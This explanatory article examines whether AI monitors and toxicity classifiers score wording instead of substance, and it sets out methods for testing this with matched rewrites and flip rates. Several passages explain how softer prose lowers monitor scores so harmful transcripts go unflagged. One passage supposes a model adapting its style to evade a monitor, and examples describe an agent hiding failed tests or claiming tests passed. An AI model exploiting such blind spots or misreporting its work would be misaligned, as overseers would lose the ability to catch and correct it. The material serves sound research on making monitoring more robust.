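# Do AI Monitors Judge Style or Substance?

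## What is an AI monitor, and when is it judging style?

An AI monitor is an automated system that scores another AI model's inputs, reasoning, actions or internal state for signs of trouble. The trouble may start with a user who wants help with something harmful, an outsider who hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read, or the model itself, which may mislead people or exceed its instructions. Developers use monitors on both public chatbots and agents. An agent is a language model working in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, writes a message or calls a tool (such as a browser, code runner or email account), receives the result and continues. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says monitoring is meant to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies so that automated safeguards or human reviewers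 can step in. It adds that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers deploy inside their own companies. Most of what those monitors read is language, which has style as well as content. To the extent that style changes a monitor's score, the monitor is measuring something other than danger.

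### From transcript to human reviewer

A monitor scores all or part of an agent's transcript, which is the record of its run. The transcript includes the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Transcripts that score at or above a threshold go on for a closer look. Probably nobody will ever read the rest.

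*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) breaks a monitor down into what input it gets, how often it checks, and how it turns that input into a score. In this set-up, the score is a suspicion rating from 1 to 10, averaged over several samples. The operator can adjust the threshold based on how many false alarms human reviewers have time to handle.

Some monitors work live and can block an action before it happens. Others work offline. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitors that review what a company's internal agents have already done, after which people judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and how to respond. Several automated steps may come between the first score and human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative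 agent and an automated investigation, followed by the human response.

Very few transcripts reach human review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures that companies have chosen to publish. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those after automated filtering and AI summarisation. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs were sent for review. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in five months of this monitoring, out of tens of millions of coding runs. Many of those conversations were attacks that OpenAI had staged, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

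A transcript therefore reaches a human reviewer only after passing a series of filters, any of which can drop it. GovAI similarly complains that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. If a transcript's wording leads even one filter to drop it, a human reviewer won't see it and can't correct the mistake.

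### What the three kinds of monitor read

Text guards, such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, are classifiers that label a request or reply safe or unsafe from its text alone. Pramod and colleagues describe them as language models tuned to read a policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe", and note that they are often tied to their own list of harm categories. The four guards tested in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) read only the user's prompt, so they had to label each request by its wording, with no information about what the model did next.

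An LLM monitor is a language model that developers prompt to look for misbehaviour in another model's transcript. The wider term, LLM judge, covers any language model prompted to give a verdict or score on another model's text or behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that LLM monitoring is now common, and that the monitor may review the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. Tool calls give the monitor more concrete evidence than a text guard gets, such as the command the agent ran. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in practical settings, monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions. But the chain of thought is prose, and it has more room for hesitation, cheerfulness or alarm than anything else in the transcript.

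An activation probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models. A probe needs access to the model's activations, which outsiders rarely have. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) covers a single fixed policy and learned from an LLM judge's labels. If that judge relies on wording, its labels can bring the same bias into the probe's training data.

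It is tempting to think that a probe gets behind the words to what the model "really" has in mind. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a short argument for caution. Let *O* be everything the model has read, *A* the activations it computes from *O*, and *Y* the outcome the monitor is trying to predict. Because *O* fixes *A* completely,

I(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0,

which means that for someone who already has *O*, the activations add no information about *Y*. They may still make the information much easier for a small classifier to extract, and that can be worth a great deal. But activations derive from the text, and the style of the text goes in with the rest.

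### Style, substance and shortcuts

Substance is what someone requests, claims, intends or does. Style is how they put it: tone, register, confidence, directness, dialect and length. Style can change while the claims and actions stay the same.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old drafts, and the agent deletes a file called draft_2.txt. It might report this flatly ("Deleted draft_2.txt."), apologetically ("Sorry to bother you with this, but I have deleted draft_2.txt.") or confidently ("All done, draft_2.txt is deleted!"). All three reports describe the same action. Whether the deletion was acceptable depends on what the user asked for and which file it was, not on the tone of the report. A monitor that gives the apologetic version a higher suspicion score than the flat one is judging style. But in real cases wording is sometimes evidence, as when an apology amounts to an admission.

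Karne defines explicitness as how directly a prompt's wording states its aim, whatever that aim is. Harmful and harmless requests can both be blunt or roundabout. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process is being explicit about something harmless.

A system built to detect harm may respond to tone because it has learned a shortcut. This fairly standard explanation goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which grouped a number of older observations under one name. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. For example, one image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed when they stood elsewhere. Another model detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new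 ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's usual rate.

Their toy experiment isolates the mechanism. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched category. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, though people would have expected the network to learn shape. The first test could not have exposed the problem, because position also matched category in the test pictures.

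Tone can act as a shortcut just as position can. If most of the harmful examples in a guard's training data are rude or blunt, and most of the harmless ones are polite, then bluntness predicts the label, and a guard that relies on it will do well on a test set drawn from the same collection. Something similar happened with dialect in toxicity classifiers, the older filters for abusive comments. Karne also treats the failures of today's monitors as an instance of shortcut learning. The idea fits LLM monitors less well. Developers often just prompt them without training them on labelled transcripts, so there may be no particular dataset in which tone and harm were correlated. Even so, the resulting behaviour could look much the same from outside.

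### Counting the errors

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

Researchers therefore often fix the threshold on harmless traffic first. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and kept that threshold while varying the wording of the harmful requests. Every monitor has the same false-alarm rate on the harmless prompts, and any change in recall must come from the requests.

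A third measure, AUROC, does without a threshold. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. If *S*⁺ is the score of the harmful case and *S*⁻ that of the harmless case, then

AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻).

A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors but is a poor guide to how an alarm will perform in practice. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent that had just read a planted instruction would carry it out. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction in at least one of ten attempts.

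The difference between AUROC and alarms matters for style because a change in tone can stop a monitor from flagging harmful transcripts without changing its AUROC. Suppose a gentle tone lowers every transcript's score by two points, whether the transcript is harmful or harmless. The ranking among the gentle transcripts stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But a monitor with its threshold fixed at 7 now misses every harmful transcript that would have scored 7 or 8 in plainer prose.

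Suppose a monitor with a 1% false positive rate and 90% recall checks 10,000 harmless transcripts and 100 harmful ones. It raises 100 false alarms and catches 90 harmful transcripts, so nearly half of the flags people read are real. If a new version of the agent adopts a brusque style, full of words like "kill", "force" and "override" for routine operations, the false positive rate might rise to 5%. If the harmful transcripts are instead written in softer prose, recall might drop to 30%.

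| Situation | False alarms | Catches | Misses | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 1% false positives, 90% recall | 100 | 90 | 10 | 47% |
| Brusque house style: 5% false positives | 500 | 90 | 10 | 15% |
| Softer harmful transcripts: 30% recall | 100 | 30 | 70 | 23% |

The agent has done nothing different in any of the three rows.

A real operator should also expect far fewer than one harmful transcript in a hundred. If the same 100 harmful transcripts were mixed with a million harmless ones, a 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is much rarer in the world than in benchmarks built to study it. They therefore report recall at a fixed false positive rate instead of F1, a common score that depends on how many harmful cases the test contains.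 Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, so their false positive rate is no more than about 0.2%. At that level, a change of style that set off one or two extra false alarms per thousand would double the number of flags.

The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per run. A monitor may check an agent many times in a single run, and each check can raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that with a 5% false positive rate per check, about 40% of harmless runs would set off at least one alarm over ten independent checks.

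A threshold also may not keep its intended false positive rate on new data. In Gao's experiment with planted instructions, thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate produced rates of 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another. Gao does not attribute this to style, but new traffic can differ in style from the traffic used to set the threshold. By Gao's formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold, or 299 for a 1% rate. An operator who wanted the same confidence for each house style separately would need that many cases in each style.

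A monitor that judges style can flag harmless text that sounds bad and pass harmful text that sounds fine. Reviewers see the false alarms, and after enough of them somebody will ask why, but no reviewer sees the harmful transcripts that the monitor missed. False alarms can also lead to more misses. A team whose flags jump from 190 to 590 will be tempted to raise the threshold until the queue is manageable again, and harmful transcripts written in mild prose are likely to be among the first to drop below it.

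## What did toxicity classifiers learn instead of toxicity?

Toxicity classifiers score comments and posts for abuse, so that a website can hide the worst or send them to a moderator. They came before today's text guards and are the best-documented case of a monitor that depends on wording. Much of the evidence is dated, since the best-known experiments ran from 2017 to 2021 and used small models or the commercial services of the time. But the errors were large, and researchers could trace several to the training data.

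### How a harmless word comes to count as abuse

The problem starts with how people collect training examples. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that abuse makes up no more than about 3% of tweets, so anyone who labels a random sample spends most of the effort on harmless text. Dataset builders therefore search for keywords and topics that attract abuse. These searches also over-sample whatever tends to appear with the keywords, such as the names of the groups under attack or the dialect of people who use the same words casually. Annotators then label the results, often without knowing who was talking to whom. A classifier trained on their labels learns which features predict the label "abusive", then flags harmless text that shares them. Its test set usually comes from the same collection, so it still scores well.

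Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, caught this happening with identity terms, the words people use for groups. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, with 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not. Early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic, which allows a rough estimate of what there was to learn:

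Pr(toxic | "gay") = Pr("gay" | toxic) × Pr(toxic) / Pr("gay") ≈ 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

A comment with that word in it was thus about six times as likely to be toxic as a random comment. The classifier had learned a real pattern in this collection of comments, but the pattern doesn't indicate whether a particular speaker is being rude. Toxic comments also tended to be shorter, so length helped predict the label too.

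To measure the bias, the team filled sentence templates with many identity terms, producing 77,000 test cases, half of them toxic. False positive rates varied widely between terms, although the classifier's AUROC on ordinary held-out comments was 0.960. The team then added 4,620 passages to the training data. These were matched for length and came from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly. The gap between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, summed across terms, fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the bias, though most of the gap remained. The retrained classifier's AUROC on ordinary comments was 0.959, so comparing the two AUROCs would not have shown that the bias had fallen.

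A model may not use every correlation in its training data, so finding out which ones it uses requires testing the model itself. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited suspect features out of texts while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the model's prediction changed. They trained two small language models on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Of ten features that correlated with the answers, one model relied on nine and the other on six. On a sentiment task, some features correlated with the label, but they found none that the model used.

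### African American English and the annotators

African American English (AAE) is a dialect spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). The "hate speech" label in the smaller collection had almost no correlation with dialect.

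Classifiers trained on these tweets reproduced the pattern. The classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English, the vocabulary typical of tweets from mostly white areas. For the classifier trained on the larger collection, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

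Overall accuracy did not reveal the bias. On the smaller collection, it was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%), presumably because so many AAE tweets were labelled "offensive" that guessing that label was usually correct. The bias let some bad tweets through as well as flagging harmless ones. Of the tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, the classifier trained on the larger collection passed 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as normal, but only 4.2% of the AAE ones.

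Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar gaps in all five Twitter datasets they tested. They used simple classifiers that count words and short phrases because they expected any bias to come mainly from the data. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers assigned a negative label, such as sexism or harassment, more often to black-aligned tweets than to white-aligned ones. The widest gap appeared in a dataset that Davidson and Weber had helped to build. The classifier trained on it labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets offensive, against 6.5% of white-aligned tweets.

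The disparity may have arisen because the two groups of tweets differed in how much abuse they contained or how often they used certain words. To check, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared a given keyword. For one keyword, the gap in "offensive" labels shrank from 2.7 times to 1.2 times, and the gap in "hate speech" labels reversed slightly. For a second keyword, a classifier trained on another dataset still labelled black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often. Individual words therefore explain a good deal of the disparity but not all of it. The team had no labels showing which tweets were actually abusive, and they concede that they can't rule out a real difference in abuse between the groups. The false positive rates from Sap and colleagues are stronger evidence because they cover only tweets that annotators had judged inoffensive.

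But that depends on the annotators' judgments, which Sap and colleagues then tested. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five ratings of each under three conditions. Some crowd workers saw only the tweet, others also saw its likely dialect, and a third group was told to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers who saw only the tweet answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% among those who also saw the dialect and 30.1% among those told to consider race.

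The tweets were the same in every condition, so the difference came from what the annotators knew. If the better-informed answers are also more accurate, many of the original labels were wrong, and a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would still have been judging dialect. The experiment alone can't establish that those answers are more accurate. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Errors in the labels are still harder to detect than errors in the sampling, because the test sets contain them too. Recruiting experts may not fix the labels. One of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested had labels from feminist and anti-racist activists, and the classifier trained on it still labelled black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

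Later tools had the same bias. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery et al., 2024) tested six off-the-shelf products, including Google's Perspective and the open-source Detoxify. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 for toxicity and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. Detoxify's scores were 0.03 and 0.76, and even a version named Detoxify Unbiased went from 0.02 to 0.53. The two sentences mean the same thing and differ only in spelling and the missing "I". Across whole datasets, AAE expressions were associated with higher toxicity scores even after the researchers controlled for grammar and subject, and leaving out texts with swear words made no significant difference. Their count of AAE expressions is a rough measure, though. They used a dictionary of more than 1,800 entries and found slightly more such expressions in interviews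 with white speakers from Ohio than in interviews with African Americans.

### The same word in harmful and harmless use

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses short test cases whose correct label is clear, whereas these studies compare groups of texts. The researchers made each harmless case by slightly changing a hateful one, for instance turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants". They chose the suite's 29 tests, which contain 3,728 cases, partly from interviews with staff at organisations that deal with online hate. They kept only cases from templates on which at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label.

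They tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, a small language model, trained on the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had studied. The others were the commercial services Perspective and SiftNinja. One test used reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Other tests covered harmless swearing, statements that reject hate (such as "No Muslim deserves to die") and counter-speech, which quotes hate to condemn it.

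| Share of cases classified correctly | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs used hatefully | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs, harmless | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Profanity used hatefully | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Profanity, harmless | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Hateful statement negated, harmless | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
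| Counter-speech quoting hate, harmless | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Three of the four classifiers could tell hateful profanity from harmless profanity very well, so they were doing more than matching bad words against a list. Yet all four got most of the reclaimed slurs wrong. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) suggests that this is because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. Results for individual slurs fit that explanation. One BERT model was right on 89.5% of the cases with one reclaimed slur and on none of the cases with three others.

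SiftNinja's high scores on other harmless text mean little, because it flagged almost nothing and caught only 9% of the hateful cases overall. Yet it flagged four out of five harmless reclaimed uses of slurs, compared with only half of the hateful uses.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the classifiers rely to some extent on crude keyword rules. They are cautious about the cause, because testing outputs can't distinguish gaps in the training data from limits of the model. The test cases are also short, about nine words on average, and have no surrounding conversation. But *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services used on real platforms, later found the same pattern across more than five million queries. The services often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate. They flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed hate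 that used coded language without naming a group.

### Five current systems in eleven languages

In 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on HateCheck and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the suite to ten more languages. The systems were a keyword list, a multilingual toxicity classifier, and three text guards (PolyGuard and a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard). For each language, they measured how often each system flagged harmless cases that look like hate, and how often it missed hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or open insults. Three of the languages show how far the results vary.

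| System | English: harmless flagged / hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged / hate missed | Hindi in Latin script: harmless flagged / hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
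| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The keyword list has no false positives in Hindi only because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the test cases, so it flags none of them. Someone who looked only at false positives would conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best.

Sabadin and colleagues also compared each system's AUROC on the hateful and harmless cases with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who labelled the same cases, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and their accuracy on harmless ones. In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. The best system in English, PolyGuard, scored 0.87, while the native speakers scored 0.99. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the human standard was low because the annotators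 had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful.

Larger models did better, though not in every language. Averaged over nine languages, AUROC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger version and PolyGuard. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, close to chance.

They argue that over-flagging and missed harm both happen because the systems judge a message by its form rather than by what it does. Such a system flags harmless messages that resemble known abuse and misses abuse that doesn't. If so, adjusting the threshold can only trade one error for the other. For example, lowering a filter's sensitivity to reduce false flags on a dialect also gives its speakers less protection from abuse. The keyword list shows the same trade-off across languages, flagging more harmless text and missing less hate where it covers more vocabulary.

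The evidence suggests a single cause but doesn't establish it. A low AUROC shows that a system can't separate the two sets of cases, which would also happen if it couldn't read romanised Hindi. The types of error are better evidence. The small Qwen3Guard flagged about two-thirds of counter-speech, and the keyword list caught veiled hate largely by matching the names of groups, which also set off its false alarms. But the hateful and harmless cases were not matched pairs, and all three guards were used outside their intended job of judging requests to a chatbot.

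Sabadin and colleagues claim in their title that harm is better recognised by behaviour, but they acknowledge that they did not build or run a system that works that way. They don't know whether such a system would match native speakers or serve different languages more evenly. The necessary test cases don't yet exist for grooming, coercion or scams. As an example of what is missing, they imagine a child receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is a warning sign from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops behaviour-based detection, so they have an interest in whether this approach works better.

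### What carries over to monitors of AI agents

The findings apply most directly to text guards such as Qwen3Guard, since a guard that receives only a user's request is in much the same position as a classifier that receives only a tweet. Any monitor trained on examples could also learn shortcuts from biased labels. Serious misbehaviour by agents is rare, as abuse is on Twitter, so developers have to stage it or search for it, and the transcripts they collect may share a tone as well as a type of harm.

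Labels for agents can be less subjective, however. An annotator can check the record to see whether an agent deleted a file it was told to keep, and the annotator's reaction to dialect doesn't affect the answer. Judging whether the agent's report was misleading is more like judging whether a tweet is offensive. An LLM monitor that reads the whole transcript also has the kind of context that changed the answers of Sap's annotators. Prompted monitors may not have been trained on a skewed dataset, and they are far larger than the classifiers of 2019. Size helped in nine of the eleven languages that Sabadin and colleagues tested but hardly at all in the other two, so its benefit is worth measuring in each setting before relying on it.

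Most people who post tweets don't know how a classifier will score them and don't change their dialect to suit it, so a test on a sample of ordinary tweets gives a fair estimate of the classifier's future errors. An AI model, by contrast, might adapt its style to the monitor, for example if its developers trained it with the monitor's score as part of the reward. Harmful transcripts could then shift towards whatever style the monitor scores as safe, and recall measured on older transcripts would overestimate the share of new harmful transcripts that the monitor catches.

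## How can a test separate style from substance?

Researchers can test whether a monitor judges style by changing only the wording of a transcript and checking whether the verdict changes. It is hard to change the wording without changing the substance, because some of the information a monitor needs exists only in the wording.

### When is wording evidence?

Suppose an agent writes in its chain of thought that it will hide a failed test from the user. That sentence is substance because it states an intention, and a monitor should give the transcript a higher score with the sentence than without it. Whether the agent states the plan cheerfully or in flat technical prose is a matter of style.

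A workable criterion is that a change of score is an error if a careful person with the full record would answer the monitor's question the same way for both versions. The answer depends on the question, since a monitor for rudeness should respond to tone and a monitor for sabotage should not. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives a formal version of the requirement. Let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would read if an irrelevant feature, such as tone, had the value *z*, and let *f* be the monitor's score. Then

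*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for any two values *z* and *z*′.

By this criterion, relying on a shortcut is an error even when it improves accuracy. Brusque transcripts in an operator's traffic may be harmful more often than polite ones, but making a transcript more brusque doesn't make it more harmful.

Adding a hedge to a report can change its style or its substance, and only the agent's tool calls show which. Suppose an agent finishes a coding task and reports either "The tests pass" or "The tests seem to pass". If it ran the tests and they all passed, the reports differ only in confidence, and a monitor for deception should treat them alike. If it never ran the tests, the first report is a false claim and the second is closer to a guess, though "seem" still suggests that the agent looked. The monitor could then reasonably give the first report a higher score for deception.

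Two versions with the same substance have the same correct verdict. If a monitor flags one and passes the other, it must be wrong about one, and a researcher can count that error without knowing which verdict was right.

### The matched-rewrite test

Matched rewrites are versions of one text written in different styles and checked to confirm that their substance is the same. A test that uses them works roughly as follows.

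1. Collect harmful and harmless transcripts, and list the actions and claims in each that the rewriting must preserve.
2. Rewrite the prose along one dimension of style, such as confidence, and leave the tool calls and their results untouched.
3. Ask people and models to check that the meaning is the same, and measure whether the style has changed.
4. Score both versions with the same monitor, more than once.
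5. Compare the verdicts pair by pair, at a threshold chosen beforehand.

Röttger and colleagues built many of HateCheck's harmless cases by slightly editing hateful ones, reversing the meaning but keeping most of the wording.

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is a careful example of using rewriting to test AI peer reviewers. A language model rewrote each of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in more confident and less confident prose. The same model did all the rewriting, so differences between the AI reviewers could not come from the rewriter. The instructions distinguished how confidently a paper states a claim from how strong the claim is. The model could make the wording more cautious, but it had to keep the scope of the claim and the evidence for it the same.

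They also counted hedging expressions to confirm that the style had changed. The originals had 1.5 per 1,000 words, the less confident versions 13.6 and the more confident ones 0.8. A separate pair of rewrites imitated native and non-native English writing but controlled less completely for confidence. The native-style versions had 2.3 hedges per 1,000 words and the non-native ones 1.5, so a small part of any difference between them could come from confidence instead of fluency.

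Another design adds text to a reply instead of rewriting it. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added a fixed piece of text before or after each of 600 model replies, leaving the replies themselves unchanged, byte for byte. This preserves the original content, but the added text can introduce new content. For example, a remark about a reply's purpose is a claim that might bear on whether the reply is harmful. The paper therefore reports separate results for additions that only comment and additions that make a new claim, since the first group is a cleaner test of style.

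Scoring each reply more than once matters because a language model can give different verdicts on identical text. When Zhou and colleagues scored the unchanged replies three times, the judges they could re-run gave inconsistent verdicts on between 0.5% and 4.8% of them. The least consistent judge changed its verdict more often on identical text than after any of the additions, so the researchers drew no conclusion about its sensitivity to style. New wording can also make a judge less consistent. One judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of the original replies but on 10.0% of them after one of the additions, so it helps to score both versions more than once.

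Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, subtract this noise. They reworded the safety policy that a judge applies, not the agent's transcript, but the calculation is the same for either:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate on identical text.

One judge, GPT-5.4-mini, changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of equivalent rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when it judged the same text again. Subtracting that baseline leaves an excess of 1.1 percentage points across all the equivalent rewordings, which is not distinguishable from zero. Without this correction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the four main judges.

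### Why harmless texts need rewriting too

If a test used only harmful texts, a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score, because its recall would be 100% in every style and its flip rate would be zero.

Karne tested the text guard Llama Guard 3 on a set of reworded harmful requests, and it originally caught 4.8% of them. After retraining on harmful requests that Karne had rewritten at three levels of explicitness, it caught 99.0%. But it also flagged 38.3% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, up from 0.5%. It had apparently replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating indirect wording as a sign of harm. When Karne added rewritten harmless prompts to the training data, the guard flagged only 1.3% of the indirectly worded harmless prompts and still caught 90.5% of the harmful requests.

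Rewriting harmless transcripts also shows whether changing the threshold could restore lost recall. If a gentle tone lowers all scores equally, a lower threshold for gentle transcripts catches the missed harmful ones without adding false alarms. If the tone lowers only the scores of harmful transcripts, a threshold low enough to catch them also flags more harmless ones.

### Counting losses and flips

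Suppose researchers write each of 200 harmful transcripts in two styles, A and B. A monitor flags 160 of them in style A and 136 in style B. It flags 130 in both styles, 30 only in style A, 6 only in style B, and 34 in neither.

| | Flagged in B | Not flagged in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in A | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Not flagged in A | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

Recall is 160/200 = 80% in style A and 136/200 = 68% in style B, a loss of 12 percentage points. The flip rate, the share of transcripts whose verdict changes, is larger:

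flip rate = (30 + 6) / 200 = 18%.

The two figures differ because the loss of recall is a net change. The 6 transcripts that the monitor catches only in style B offset 6 of the 30 that it loses, so the loss is (30 − 6)/200. The flip rate is (30 + 6)/200 because the verdict depended on the wording in both groups. If 18 transcripts had flipped in each direction, the flip rate would still have been 18%, but recall would have been identical in the two styles, and someone who compared only recall would have concluded that wording made no difference.

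McNemar's test estimates whether a net change is larger than chance would produce. It ignores the 164 transcripts with the same verdict in both styles and looks only at the 36 that flipped. If neither style made the monitor more likely to flag a transcript, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then average zero, with a standard deviation of √36 = 6. The actual difference is 24, or four standard deviations, and McNemar's statistic is the square of that:

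χ² = (30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16.

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7 times in 100,000. The test can't establish much with few flips. Even five flips that all went the same way would not reach the usual 5% significance level.

McNemar's statistic would be zero if 18 transcripts flipped each way, so it can't detect an effect of wording when the flips cancel out. In that case, it is more useful to compare the flip rate with how often the monitor changes its verdict on identical text. If this monitor did so 5% of the time, its 18% flip rate would be 13 percentage points higher than that baseline.

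Some studies count flips in one direction only. Zhou and colleagues take the replies that a judge scored correctly in their original form and report the share it then gets wrong. By that definition, with style A as the original, the flip rate here would be 30/160, or 18.75%. The 6 transcripts that the monitor catches only in the new wording don't count. The two definitions give similar rates here, but a monitor with low recall can have a high one-way flip rate while few of its verdicts change overall.

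### Does the monitor use its evidence?

A monitor that gives every transcript the same score has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate is reassuring only if there is also evidence that the monitor responds to substance.

One check is a word-count baseline, a classifier that uses the words in a text but ignores their order. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) includes such classifiers beside monitors that read a model's internals. If the baseline does as well as the monitor, vocabulary alone is enough to pass the test, so a good score doesn't show whether the monitor relies on vocabulary or on something more. To find out, researchers can remove the words that best predict the label and score the texts again, as some studies of activation probes do. A large drop in performance suggests that the monitor depends on those words, but the drop is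 hard to interpret if they include words like "password" or "delete", which may describe what the agent did.

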